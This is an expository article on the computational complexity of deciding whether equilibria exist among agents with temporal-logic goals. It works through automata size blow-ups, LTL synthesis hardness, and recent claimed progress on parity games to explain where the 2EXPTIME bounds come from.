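# Existence and verification of equilibria among agents with temporal-logic goals, and where the 2EXPTIME bounds come from

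## Agents, goals, equilibria and the two questions asked about them

Equilibrium analysis is a branch of theoretical computer science that deals with systems of several independent agents, each with its own goal. It models a system as a machine with states and expresses goals in temporal logic, both taken from formal verification, the study of how to prove that programs behave correctly. It takes the concept of an equilibrium from game theory, where it means a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Researchers study how much time or memory a computer needs to find out whether a system has an equilibrium of a certain kind, or whether a particular combination of strategies is one.

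Classical verification has only two parties, a system that tries to enforce a property and an environment that tries to prevent it. This model doesn't fit systems with more agents. Rajasekaran and Vardi point out in *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that the same two agents may cooperate at one stage of a run and compete at the next. An equilibrium is a way to treat all these relations at once.

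When the goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in doubly exponential time. For a closely related kind of goal, Rajasekaran and Vardi argue that the 2EXPTIME bound comes entirely from reasoning about the goals themselves, so we can learn little from it about the strategic interaction. Judging such a claim requires exact definitions of the agents, goals and equilibria.

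### The system

A concurrent system has a finite set $V$ of states, a starting state $v_0 \in V$, and $k$ agents numbered $0$ to $k-1$. Agent $i$ has a finite set $A_i$ of at least two actions. A decision is a tuple with one action for each agent, and $D = A_0 \times \dots \times A_{k-1}$ is the set of all decisions. The transition function $\tau : V \times D \to V$ maps the current state and the decision to the next state. Each state has a label listing the basic facts that hold there, such as "the printer is busy".

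At each step of an infinite play, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and $\tau$ gives the next state. The resulting infinite sequence of states is a run. There is no randomness until a much later section. If each of $k$ agents has two actions, there are $2^k$ possible decisions, so a complete table of $\tau$ is exponentially long in the number of agents. The section on goals of reaching a state discusses the consequences.

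*Iterated Boolean Games* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2014) studies a special case with a trivial transition function. Each agent has on-off variables that only it can set, and it sets all of them anew at every step. The state is just the latest decision, so $\tau(s,d) = d$, and a run is the sequence of joint settings. Much of the literature uses this model for its simplicity. In *Verification and Realizability in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Systems* (2022), Rajasekaran and Vardi adopt it for ease of presentation and state that their complexity results would be the same for general systems. Four years later, however, they argue that a hardness proof for a restricted model does not automatically carry over to the general one, because the general model has a longer input.

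The running example is an iterated Boolean game with two agents. Agent 0 controls the variable $p$ and Agent 1 controls the variable $q$. Agent 0's goal is that at some step both variables are on. Agent 1's goal is that at some step $q$ is on and $p$ is off.

### Goals as formulas

An agent's goal is a condition on the run, and a run either meets it or misses it. There are no degrees of success, and an agent does not care which of the successful runs it gets. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed as a language for specifying programs, expresses such conditions. It adds to "and", "or" and "not" the operators $\mathbf{X}$ ("next"), $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually"), $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") and $\mathbf{U}$ ("until"). Three formulas, read aloud:

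- $\mathbf{F}(p \wedge q)$ is "eventually $p$ and $q$". It holds if some step has both variables on. This is Agent 0's goal, and Agent 1's is $\mathbf{F}(q \wedge \neg p)$, "eventually $q$ and not $p$".
- $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{crash}$ is "always not crash". It holds if the system never enters a crash state.
- $\mathbf{GF}\,p$ is "always eventually $p$". From every step onwards there is still a step with $p$ on, which amounts to $p$ being on infinitely often.

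Two of the operators are enough to define the others. The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ holds at step $t$ if $\psi$ holds at some step $t' \geq t$ and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $t$ up to but excluding $t'$. $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ is short for "true until $\varphi$", and $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ is short for "not eventually not $\varphi$".

Many natural goals are about completing something, such as a download. Such goals can be expressed in LTLf, which has the same operators as LTL but interprets formulas over finite runs. The agents still play forever, so by convention an infinite run satisfies an LTLf goal if some finite prefix of it does. This doesn't change the running example, because a run has a step with $p$ and $q$ both on exactly when some finite prefix has one.

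The convention changes the meaning of other formulas considerably. For example, a prefix of length one satisfies "always $p$" if $p$ is on at the first step, so the goal reduces to "$p$ at the first step". *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2020) points out that one run can also meet both a formula and its negation. If $p$ alternates between off and on, some prefixes end with $p$ on and others with $p$ off, so the run meets both "$p$ holds at the last step" and its negation. Failing to meet a goal is therefore different from meeting its negation, and algorithms for equilibria have to account for the difference, because an agent loses when no prefix satisfies its goal. Goals of this kind also cannot express "always eventually $p$", because no finite prefix can determine whether it holds.

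That paper uses LDLf, a logic that extends LTLf with regular expressions. An LDLf formula can require, for instance, that a client upload a packet at every odd step until a download completes. Neither LTL nor LTLf can express this requirement.

### Strategies and the run they produce

A strategy for agent $i$ is a function $\pi_i : V^* \to A_i$ that maps each finite history of the game to the agent's next action. The agent sees the full history, which in an iterated Boolean game includes the other agents' past moves, but nothing of the current step. A strategy profile $\pi = \langle \pi_0, \dots, \pi_{k-1} \rangle$ contains one strategy for each agent. Since the strategies and the system are deterministic, a profile produces exactly one run, called the primary trace.

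An algorithm cannot take a function on infinitely many histories as input, so problems that require strategies as input represent them as transducers, finite-state machines that read the history one step at a time and output an action in each state. "Keep $p$ on" is a transducer with one state. "Keep $p$ on until $q$ has been on once, then keep it off" has two states, one for each phase, and moves from the first to the second when it reads a step with $q$ on.

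A finite machine has bounded memory, so it cannot produce every run. For example, it cannot play $a$ once and $b$ once, then each twice, then each three times, and so on. This does not limit which LTL goals agents can achieve together. Gutierrez and colleagues use the fact that every satisfiable LTL formula holds on some run that, after a finite beginning, repeats one finite block forever. Each agent can play its part of such a run with a machine whose actions do not depend on what the others do. Agents need to observe one another only to respond to deviations, which matters for equilibria.

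### Equilibria and their winners

A profile $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent that misses its goal on the primary trace could meet it by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Agents that meet their goals cannot do better, so only those that miss them need to be checked.

For a set $W$ of agents, a $W$-equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the agents in $W$, and no others, meet their goals. One game can have equilibria in which different sets of agents succeed. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a game with the same division of variables as the running example, in which one agent wants both variables on infinitely often and the other wants both off infinitely often. If the first always plays "on" and the second always plays "off", both fail, but neither can succeed by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. If both alternate in step, both succeed, which is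 also an equilibrium. A designer who wants certain agents to succeed, and perhaps certain malicious ones to fail, will be interested in the $W$-equilibria for a particular $W$.

Rajasekaran and Vardi split the definition into two conditions in the 2022 paper. First, the primary trace must meet the goals of exactly the agents in $W$. Second, for each agent $j$ outside $W$, no run in which $j$ plays as it likes and everybody else follows the profile may meet $j$'s goal. Runs other than the primary trace never occur if all agents follow the profile, but the strategies must still cover them, because what the other agents would do there keeps $j$ from deviating.

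An auction in the same 2014 paper illustrates this. At each step the price rises by £1 and each of two bidders can raise a hand to bid. The item goes to whoever is still bidding when the other stops. In one equilibrium, the bidder with the lower reserve price gets the item for nothing. That bidder's strategy is to bid forever if the rival bids in the first round, so the rival gains nothing by bidding. The definition of equilibrium does not require that carrying out the threat would benefit the bidder who makes it.

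### The running example, worked by hand

The two agents allow four possible sets of winners. Three of them have an equilibrium.

- $W = \emptyset$. Agent 0 keeps $p$ on forever and Agent 1 keeps $q$ off forever. Neither goal comes true. Agent 0 cannot change that, as it needs $q$, and Agent 1 cannot either, as it needs a step with $p$ off.
- $W = \{0\}$. Both agents keep their variables on forever. Agent 0 succeeds at the first step. Agent 1 would again need $p$ to be off, and Agent 0 never switches it off.
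- $W = \{0,1\}$. Agent 1 keeps $q$ on forever, and Agent 0 has $p$ on at the first step and off afterwards. The first step meets Agent 0's goal and the second meets Agent 1's. With no losers there is nothing more to check.

There is no equilibrium for $W = \{1\}$. In such an equilibrium Agent 1 would meet its goal, so $q$ would be on at some step of the primary trace. At the first such step $p$ would be off, since otherwise Agent 0 would also meet its goal. Suppose Agent 0 plays as before until that step and switches $p$ on there. Agent 1 has seen the same history, so it still switches $q$ on, and both variables are on together. Agent 0 then meets its goal by changing only its own strategy, so the original profile was not an equilibrium.

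The argument depends on simultaneous moves. If Agent 1 could see $p$ before setting $q$, it could turn $q$ on exactly when $p$ is off. Agent 0 could then never succeed, and if it keeps $p$ off, the result is an equilibrium for $\{1\}$. The order of moves within a step is therefore part of the problem's definition, and it needs some care in later proofs.

The case $W = \emptyset$ also shows that the primary trace alone does not determine whether a profile is an equilibrium. If Agent 0 instead uses the two-state transducer from above, which keeps $p$ on until $q$ has been on once and then keeps $p$ off, the primary trace does not change. Agent 1 still keeps $q$ off, so $p$ is always on and $q$ always off. But this profile is not an equilibrium, because Agent 1 can switch $q$ on at the first two steps, and $p$ is off at the second. We compute the four answers in a later section using automata.

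### The two questions, and a third with a similar name

Two decision problems, problems with a yes-or-no answer, run through everything that follows.

- Realizability. The input is a system with a goal for each agent, and a set $W$ of agents. The output is "yes" if some strategy profile is a $W$-equilibrium, and "no" otherwise.
- Verification. The input is a system with goals, a set $W$, and a strategy profile in the form of one transducer per agent. The output is "yes" if this profile is a $W$-equilibrium, and "no" otherwise.

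In the running example, the answer to realizability is "no" only for $\{1\}$. For the profile "$p$ always on, $q$ always off", the answer to verification is "yes" for $\emptyset$ and "no" for every other set, because a profile has only one set of winners.

Realizability is sometimes called "constrained existence" or "non-emptiness". In the work of Gutierrez and others, "non-emptiness" means the question of whether any Nash equilibrium exists, with no $W$ in the input. One can answer it by trying all $2^k$ sets in turn. An algorithm that already uses exponential time has enough time for this, and one limited to polynomial memory has enough memory, since it needs to store only the current set. Verification is also called "membership" or "Is-NE".

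Rational verification is the problem of checking whether a temporal formula $\varphi$ holds when a system's agents play an equilibrium, rather than in everything the system could do. The formula expresses a property that interests the designer and need not be any agent's goal. E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether $\varphi$ holds on the run of some Nash equilibrium, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether it holds on the run of every one. *Rational verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021) motivates this approach with eBay auctions, where bidders wait until the last moment before the deadline. An analysis of everything the auction software could do would not predict this behaviour, because it follows from what bidders want. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) treats E-Nash as the key question of the field.

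If $\varphi$ is "eventually $q$" in the running example, the answer to E-Nash is "yes" because of the equilibrium in which both variables stay on, and the answer to A-Nash is "no" because of the one in which $q$ stays off. If $\varphi$ is instead "if eventually $q$ and not $p$, then eventually $p$ and $q$", it holds on every equilibrium run, which is equivalent to $\{1\}$ having no equilibrium.

With LTL goals, realizability is a special case of E-Nash in which $\varphi$ is the formula expressing that every goal in $W$ holds and every other goal fails. Verification is less closely related to E-Nash because it concerns one given profile, whereas E-Nash ranges over all profiles. Abate and colleagues report that, for iterated Boolean games with LTL goals, verification is PSPACE-complete, while non-emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash are all 2EXPTIME-complete.

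### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory measures the time or memory an algorithm needs as a function of the length $n$ of its input. PTIME contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE those solvable with polynomial memory. EXPTIME allows time $2^{r(n)}$ for some polynomial $r$, and 2EXPTIME allows $2^{2^{r(n)}}$. With $r(n) = n$ and an input of length 10, the exponential bound is 1,024 steps, and the doubly exponential bound is a number with 309 digits.

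Each class contains the one before it:

$$\text{PTIME} \subseteq \text{PSPACE} \subseteq \text{EXPTIME} \subseteq \text{2EXPTIME}.$$

The middle inclusion holds because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and if it runs for more steps than that, it repeats one and loops forever. A polynomial-memory algorithm can search a graph with exponentially many nodes, provided that each node has a short name and the edges are easy to compute. It never writes the graph down, but keeps one node in memory and guesses the next. Guessing adds no power here, because by Savitch's theorem a deterministic algorithm can do the same search with the square of the memory. Many of the PSPACE results on verification come from a search of this kind.

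Some of the inclusions are provably strict. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in doubly exponential time but not in exponential time. The proof builds a doubly exponential-time machine that simulates each exponential-time machine on that machine's own description and gives the opposite answer, so no exponential-time machine solves the same problem. EXPTIME therefore differs from 2EXPTIME, and so does PSPACE, which lies inside EXPTIME. The theorem also separates PTIME from EXPTIME. It does not separate PSPACE from EXPTIME, so a result that moves a problem from PSPACE to EXPTIME shows a real increase in difficulty only if the two classes differ.

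A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a reduction. A problem is complete for the class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. To prove completeness, one gives an algorithm for the upper bound and a reduction for the lower bound. For 2EXPTIME the lower bound needs no unproved assumption, because an exponential-time algorithm for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem would yield exponential-time algorithms for the entire class, contradicting the time hierarchy theorem. An upper bound alone is much weaker evidence of difficulty, since a faster algorithm may exist and every problem in PTIME is also in 2EXPTIME.

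Complexity is measured relative to the length of the input. If the same goal or system is written in an exponentially shorter form, an algorithm that took exponential time may take doubly exponential time in the new length, even though it performs the same steps.

### Goals as automata

For goals on finite runs, one can measure exactly how much it matters how the goals are written. A finite automaton reads a finite word letter by letter, moving between finitely many states, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. Here the letters are the steps of a run, and an agent whose goal is given by an automaton meets that goal if the automaton accepts some prefix of the run. There are three kinds of finite automaton.

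In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the current state and input letter determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton (NFA) may have several possible next states, and it accepts if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. An alternating automaton (AFA) can combine next states with "and" as well as "or". At an "and", the computation splits into copies that must all accept.

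DFAs, NFAs and AFAs recognise the same conditions, but can need very different numbers of states. For binary words whose $n$-th letter from the end is 1, an NFA with $n+1$ states guesses which letter that is and then counts to the end. A DFA cannot guess, so it must remember the last $n$ letters, which takes $2^n$ states. Any $n$-state NFA can be converted to a DFA with at most $2^n$ states, each recording a set of states the NFA could be in. For words over $m$ letters in which every letter occurs, an AFA with $m+2$ states sends out one copy to wait for each letter, whereas an NFA must remember which letters it has seen and needs $2^m$ states. In the worst case, an NFA with a single initial state needs exactly $2^n+1$ states to match an $n$-state AFA, a result that *Operations on Boolean and Alternating Finite Automata* (2023) collects from earlier work.

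Converting an AFA to an NFA can increase its size exponentially, and converting the NFA to a DFA can do so again, so the growth from AFA to DFA can be doubly exponential. An LTLf formula translates into an AFA of about the same size, and therefore into an NFA of exponential size and a DFA of doubly exponential size. This double blow-up is an obvious candidate explanation for the 2 in 2EXPTIME, and it arises even with a single agent.

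### How to attribute a cost

A candidate explanation needs a test. Two checks recur in the later sections.

One way to find where a complexity bound comes from is to change a single ingredient, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the complexity class changes. For example, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2022) find that realizability for iterated Boolean games is PSPACE-complete if the goals are DFAs, EXPTIME-complete if they are NFAs, and 2EXPTIME-complete if they are AFAs. The agents, the order of moves and the notion of equilibrium are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from how succinctly the input describes the goals. They call the gaps strict in their abstract. This is proven for the gaps between AFAs and the other two, but the gap between DFAs and NFAs is strict only if PSPACE and EXPTIME differ. The method is also coarse, since a change that leaves the class the same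 may still slow every known algorithm badly, as $2^n$ and $2^{kn}$ are both exponential.

The other check is to see what the hardness proof uses. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that verification with LTL goals is PSPACE-hard using a game with one agent. They take any formula $\varphi$, add a fresh variable $p$, and give the agent the goal "$\varphi$ and $p$" together with a strategy that keeps every variable off. This strategy misses the goal, so it is an equilibrium exactly when no other strategy achieves the goal, that is, when no run satisfies $\varphi$. Deciding whether a formula has a satisfying run is already PSPACE-hard. The difficulty of the goal is therefore enough to make verification PSPACE-hard, even without interaction between agents.

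The number of agents can also make verification hard. In the 2022 paper, Rajasekaran and Vardi prove the same problem PSPACE-hard with goals that are tiny DFAs, which check little more than whether a given symbol eventually appears. Their proof uses $n$ agents, each representing one cell of a Turing machine's tape, and the difficulty comes almost entirely from following all $n$ strategies at once. Simple goals therefore do not make verification easy when a profile has many agents, although the one-agent proof alone would suggest that they do.

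## One system against a hostile environment

To find out how much of a 2EXPTIME bound comes from equilibria, we first need the complexity of a problem without them. In LTL realizability, one system has one goal, and its environment may behave in any way. Constructing a system from its specification is called synthesis. In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) trace synthesis back to Church and credit its modern form to Pnueli and Rosner, whose 1989 algorithm constructs transducers from LTL formulas.

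The system sets some of the variables, called outputs, and the environment sets the rest, called inputs. Both sides still move simultaneously. A formula $\varphi$ is realizable if the system has a strategy under which $\varphi$ holds for every sequence of inputs.

Realizability is much stronger than satisfiability, which requires only one run on which $\varphi$ holds. "Always, if there is a request, then eventually a grant" is realizable, since the system can grant at every step. "There is a grant at the first step exactly if there is a request at the second" is satisfiable but not realizable, because the environment can see whether the system granted at the first step and then make a request at the second exactly if it did not. In a file-sharing example from Fisman and colleagues, an agent wants to download infinitely often but can do so only while another agent uploads. It cannot guarantee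 this against a hostile environment, because the environment can refuse to upload. They conclude that hostility is often the wrong assumption, since real peers also want downloads and respond to reciprocity.

### From the formula to a game

The algorithm has three steps, and the first two each cause an exponential blowup. Pnueli and Rosner originally used automata on infinite trees. The version below, which ends with a game, is a later formulation of the same idea.

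1. Translate the formula, of length $n$, into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. This kind of automaton reads infinite words and accepts if some run of it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Each state records a set of subformulas that the automaton has guessed to hold from here on. If it has recorded "$p$ until $q$", then either $q$ holds now, or $p$ holds now and the next state records "$p$ until $q$" again. The accepting states make sure that $q$ does eventually come. A formula of length $n$ has at most $n$ subformulas, so there are $2^{O(n)}$ states.

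2. Make the automaton deterministic. For finite words it is enough to record the set of states that the automaton could be in. For infinite words this loses information, because many different runs may each touch an accepting state once without any single run doing so infinitely often. A construction by Shmuel Safra solves this by recording a tree of such sets. From $m$ states it produces $2^{O(m \log m)}$, which for $m = 2^{O(n)}$ is $2^{2^{O(n)}}$. The result is a parity automaton, in which every state carries a number called its priority, and a run is accepting if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. There are only $O(m)$ priorities.

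3. Play a game on the automaton. A token starts on the initial state. At each step the system picks outputs, the environment then picks inputs, and the token moves to the state that the automaton reaches on reading both. The system wins if the lowest priority seen infinitely often is even. The formula is realizable exactly if the system can force a win.

In a parity game, a player who can win has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. The third step therefore also produces the system. Fixing the strategy's choice of outputs in each state turns the automaton into a transducer that realizes the formula.

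The second step makes the automaton deterministic because a game played on a nondeterministic automaton can have the wrong winner, even if the automaton accepts the right runs. Take the goal "the input $r$ is on at the second step, or it is off at the second step", which every run satisfies. A nondeterministic automaton may guess at the first step which of the two will happen and then check its guess. If the system makes this guess during the game, the environment sees it and sets $r$ the other way, so the system loses a game that it should win. A deterministic automaton makes no guesses that the environment could contradict.

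In satisfiability, no opponent can invalidate a nondeterministic guess, so an algorithm can search the Büchi automaton for one accepting run using polynomial memory. The second exponential therefore arises because an opponent forces us to use deterministic automata, and some LTL formulas need deterministic automata of doubly exponential size.

### A condition with a doubly exponential automaton

Let a run consist of blocks of $n$ bits, each preceded by a letter *start*. At some point a letter *mark* appears, once, and $n$ more bits follow it. The condition is that these last $n$ bits repeat some earlier block. In LTL, with $\mathbf{X}^i$ for $i$ "next" operators in a row:

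$$\mathbf{F}\Big(\mathit{start} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\ \bigvee_{b\in\{0,1\}} \big(\mathbf{X}^i b \wedge \mathbf{F}(\mathit{mark} \wedge \mathbf{X}^i b)\big)\Big)$$

In words, there is a block whose $i$-th bit equals the $i$-th bit after the mark, for every $i$ from 1 to $n$. A second formula, $\neg\mathit{mark}\ \mathbf{U}\ (\mathit{mark} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{mark})$, requires that *mark* occur exactly once. Together they contain $2n(n+1)+1$ "next" operators, so their length is polynomial in $n$.

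A nondeterministic automaton can guess at some *start* that this is the block to be repeated, store its $n$ bits, wait for the mark and compare. This takes $2^{n+2}-1$ states. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it must store the set of all blocks seen so far. Suppose that two beginnings of a run, containing different sets of blocks, led it to the same state. Some block $w$ is in one set and not in the other. If both runs then continue identically, with the mark and $w$, the automaton accepts both or rejects both, but only one of them meets the condition. Each set of blocks therefore needs its own state, and the $2^n$ possible blocks form $2^{2^n}$ sets.

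| $n$ | "Next" operators in the formula | States, nondeterministic | States, deterministic (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 31 | 256 |
| 4 | 41 | 63 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 61 | 127 | 4,294,967,296 |

The same argument applies to the system we want to build. Suppose the environment sends the blocks, and the system must output, one step after the last block, whether that block has occurred before. The formula is still short and the system can satisfy it, but any transducer that does so has at least $2^{2^n}$ states. An algorithm that always writes out the transducer therefore takes at least doubly exponential time. This doesn't by itself show that deciding whether a transducer exists is hard, because one can sometimes know that a machine exists without constructing it.

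### Why the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard

The hardness proof uses alternating Turing machines, in which two players take turns choosing the next move. One player aims for acceptance and the other for rejection, and the machine accepts if the first player can force acceptance. The problems these machines can solve with exponential memory are exactly those in 2EXPTIME, so it is enough to translate such a machine and its input into a short LTL formula that is realizable if and only if the machine accepts.

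The system must output the machine's computation one configuration at a time, cell by cell. Each configuration has $2^n$ tape cells, and each cell is written as an $n$-bit address and a symbol. Between configurations, the system chooses the accepting player's moves through its outputs, and the environment chooses the rejecting player's moves through its inputs. The formula requires that the computation be correct and reach acceptance. Most of this is easy to express. For instance, the formula can check that addresses count upwards by comparing neighbouring cells, which are only a few multiples of $n$ steps apart.

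The formula must check that each cell follows correctly from the cells around the same address in the previous configuration. Those cells are more than $2^n$ steps earlier, so reaching them with "next" operators would make the formula exponentially long. The environment therefore gets an extra input, an objection, which it may raise once, at the last step of a cell. If it does, the formula requires that this cell be correct. The formula finds the matching cell in the previous configuration by comparing the $n$ address bits one by one, as with the block after the mark above.

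If the system writes a wrong symbol in any cell, the formula fails on a run in which the environment objects at that cell. A system that wins against every environment must therefore write a correct computation. The environment must object at the end of the cell, because if it objected at the start, the system could write that cell correctly and falsify all the others.

This makes LTL realizability 2EXPTIME-complete, so no exponential-time algorithm can solve it. The later proofs for several agents obtain the same lower bound by reducing this two-player problem to the multi-agent one.

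### Finite runs give a simpler game at the same price

Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi proved in 2015 that realizability is also 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf goals. The formula still becomes a DFA of doubly exponential size, but the construction needs no Safra trees or priorities. The system wins as soon as the token reaches an accepting state.

Such a reachability game can be solved in time linear in the size of the graph. The algorithm starts with the set of accepting states and repeatedly adds every position where the system has a move into the set, and every position where all the environment's moves lead into it. When there are no more positions to add, the resulting set, called an attractor, contains exactly the positions from which the system wins.

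The repeated-block condition concerns a finite part of the run, so the DFA can still need $2^{2^n}$ states. The hardness proof also carries over, because an accepting computation is finite. Replacing the parity game with a trivial one does not change the complexity class, which is good evidence that solving the parity game was not what made the problem hard.

### The complexity of parity games today

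Parity games are nevertheless a famous problem in their own right, and their status has changed recently. Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether they can be solved in polynomial time. There was reason to expect so, because the problem lies in both NP and coNP, and few such problems lack a known polynomial-time algorithm. It lies in both because whichever player wins has a winning strategy that depends only on the position, and this strategy is a short table with one move per position. Once the strategy is fixed, we can check in polynomial time that the other player cannot reach a cycle with the wrong lowest priority.

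For a long time the best algorithms took time around $n^{\sqrt{n}}$ on games with $n$ positions. In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain and three colleagues reduced this to $n^{\log m + 6}$, where $m$ is the number of priorities. This bound is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically. The blog Computational Complexity (2024) described the result as a surprising solution to a long-standing problem.

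Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, a preprint from November of that year, proposes a polynomial algorithm that runs in time $O(n^2(n+e))$ on a game with $e$ edges. It looks for a dominion, a region in which one player can stay forever and win, removes it and repeats. However, the algorithm as the preprint defines it gives a wrong answer on a game with four positions:

- $w$ has priority 3 and leads to $x$.
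- $x$ has priority 4, and there the player Odd, who wants the lowest recurring priority to be odd, chooses between $y$ and $z$.
- $y$ has priority 0 and leads back to $w$.
- $z$ has priority 4 and leads back to $x$.

Every play either visits $y$ infinitely often, so that the lowest recurring priority is 0, or ends up alternating between $x$ and $z$, where it is 4, so Odd loses from every position. To look for a region where Odd wins, the algorithm first takes the odd-priority position $w$ and adds all positions from which Odd can force a visit to $w$, which gives all four positions. Then it tests whether the opponent can force the play from $w$ into $y$, the one position with a lower even priority. The opponent cannot, since Odd can keep the play alternating between $x$ and $z$, so the algorithm removes nothing and declares Odd the winner everywhere. The correctness proof overlooks that Odd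 can return to $w$ or avoid $y$, but cannot do both.

A polynomial algorithm arrived a year later through simple stochastic games, in which some positions move the token at random, and one player tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target while the other tries to minimise it. Parity games translate into these games in polynomial time. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou's *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* does this in one step, even for parity games that already contain random moves, using a gadget that removes the priorities. Such a gadget can be thought of as ending the game with a tiny probability at each visit to a position, in a win if the priority there is even and a loss if it is odd. If the probabilities are much larger for lower priorities, the lowest recurring priority almost always decides the result.

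No translation in the other direction was known, so stochastic games looked like the harder problem. By October 2026 they too had quasi-polynomial algorithms, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts that an internal OpenAI model produced. On 28 November Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reported a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which include simple stochastic games. Combined with the reduction, this puts parity games in PTIME, which Emerson and Jutla had posed as an open question 35 years earlier.

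### Why the 2EXPTIME bound remains

An algorithm for parity games is polynomial in the size of the game, but the input to LTL realizability is the formula. Suppose a formula of length $n$ produces a game with $N = 2^{2^n}$ positions and $d = 2^n$ priorities, ignoring constants. The running time depends on the game solver as follows.

| Game solver | Steps on the game | Steps in terms of $n$ | At $n = 5$ |
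|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in the priorities | $N^d$ | $2^{4^n}$ | $2^{1024}$ |
| Quasi-polynomial (2017) | $N^{\log d + 6}$ | $2^{(n+6)2^n}$ | $2^{352}$ |
| Polynomial, of degree 4 | $N^4$ | $2^{4 \cdot 2^n}$ | $2^{128}$ |

The three functions differ enormously, but all are doubly exponential. Even the crudest solver was good enough for the upper bound, because the number of priorities is singly exponential and only increases the second exponent. Even with a solver that took no time, the method would still be doubly exponential, because the game has $2^{2^n}$ positions to write down. The lower bound holds for every algorithm, including those that never construct a game, so no progress on parity games could have contradicted it.

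Faster parity-game solvers do change the complexity when the input is already a game, or when the goal is given as a deterministic parity automaton. There is then no blow-up to outweigh the time spent solving the game, so the complexity class of the whole problem can depend on whether parity games are in PTIME.

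## Existence of an equilibrium when every agent has an LTL goal

Equilibrium analysis replaces the hostile environment of synthesis with agents that have their own goals. Fisman and colleagues approached this problem from synthesis in 2009 and named it rational synthesis. Gutierrez and colleagues approached it from repeated games, presenting iterated Boolean games at IJCAI in 2013. Both groups proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete when the goals are LTL formulas, the same complexity as synthesis against a hostile environment.

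### Rational synthesis

The input is an LTL formula $\varphi_0$ for the system and formulas $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ for the agents in its environment. A solution is a strategy for the system and one for each agent. The resulting run must satisfy $\varphi_0$, and the agents' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium, or another kind of stable profile, with the system's strategy fixed.

The definition exempts the system from the equilibrium condition because the designer controls it. For Nash equilibria this exemption makes no difference, since the system's goal already holds and it cannot gain by deviating. Rational synthesis therefore amounts to finding a $W$-equilibrium in which $W$ contains the system and possibly other agents.

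The file-sharing agent that could guarantee nothing against a hostile environment can now succeed. It uploads at the first step and afterwards copies what the other agent did one step earlier. The other agent can then download infinitely often only if it also uploads infinitely often, which is all the first agent needs. If both play this way, both goals hold. *Synthesis with rational environments* (Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi, 2016) calls this version cooperative because it assumes that agents follow the suggested strategies as long as these form an equilibrium.

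Fisman and colleagues solve the problem for three notions of a stable profile:

- In a dominant-strategy solution, each agent's strategy is at least as good as any other it could use, whatever the others do.
- In a Nash equilibrium, it only has to be as good as any other against the strategies that the others actually use.
- In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the Nash condition must hold after every possible history, including histories that the profile itself never produces.

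Subgame perfection rules out empty threats like the one in the auction. Fisman and colleagues illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the proposer demands everything and the responder rejects every proposal, these strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which both get nothing. The equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because the responder would do better to accept any proposal that leaves them something.

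### Strategy logic and trees

The upper bound uses strategy logic, an extension of temporal logic with variables that stand for whole strategies. Write $\varphi_i(y)$ for "$\varphi_i$ holds on the run that the profile $y$ produces", and $(y_{-i}, z_i)$ for the profile $y$ with agent $i$'s strategy replaced by $z_i$. The existence of a solution with a Nash equilibrium is then one formula:

$$\exists y_0 \dots \exists y_n \Big( \varphi_0(y) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \forall z_i \big( \varphi_i(y_{-i}, z_i) \rightarrow \varphi_i(y) \big) \Big)$$

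For dominant strategies, the universal quantifier ranges over complete profiles. Subgame perfection also needs a quantifier over histories, which strategy logic lacked, so Fisman and colleagues added one.

The decision procedure for such formulas represents a profile as an infinite tree. Each node stands for a finite history and has one child for each possible next joint choice. Its label records the action that each strategy prescribes after that history. The only branch that follows the labels at every node is the primary trace. An automaton on infinite trees can check whether $\varphi_0$ holds along this branch. For an existential quantifier, the automaton guesses the labels of the quantified strategy.

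The method takes $(d+1)$-fold exponential time, where $d$ is the number of times the formula switches between "there exists" and "for all". All three notions need one switch, from "there is a profile" to "for every deviation", so the method takes doubly exponential time.

### The lower bound

Fisman and colleagues argue for hardness in one sentence, saying that synthesis against a hostile environment reduces to rational synthesis with one agent whose goal is "true". This reduction does not work under their cooperative definition. The goal "true" is satisfied whatever the agent does, so a solution can assign the agent whichever inputs suit the system. For example, no system can enforce the formula "there is a grant at the first step exactly if there is a request at the second", but a system that grants at the first step and an agent that requests at the second form a solution. The reduction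 therefore tests only whether $\varphi_0$ is satisfiable, and establishes no more than PSPACE-hardness.

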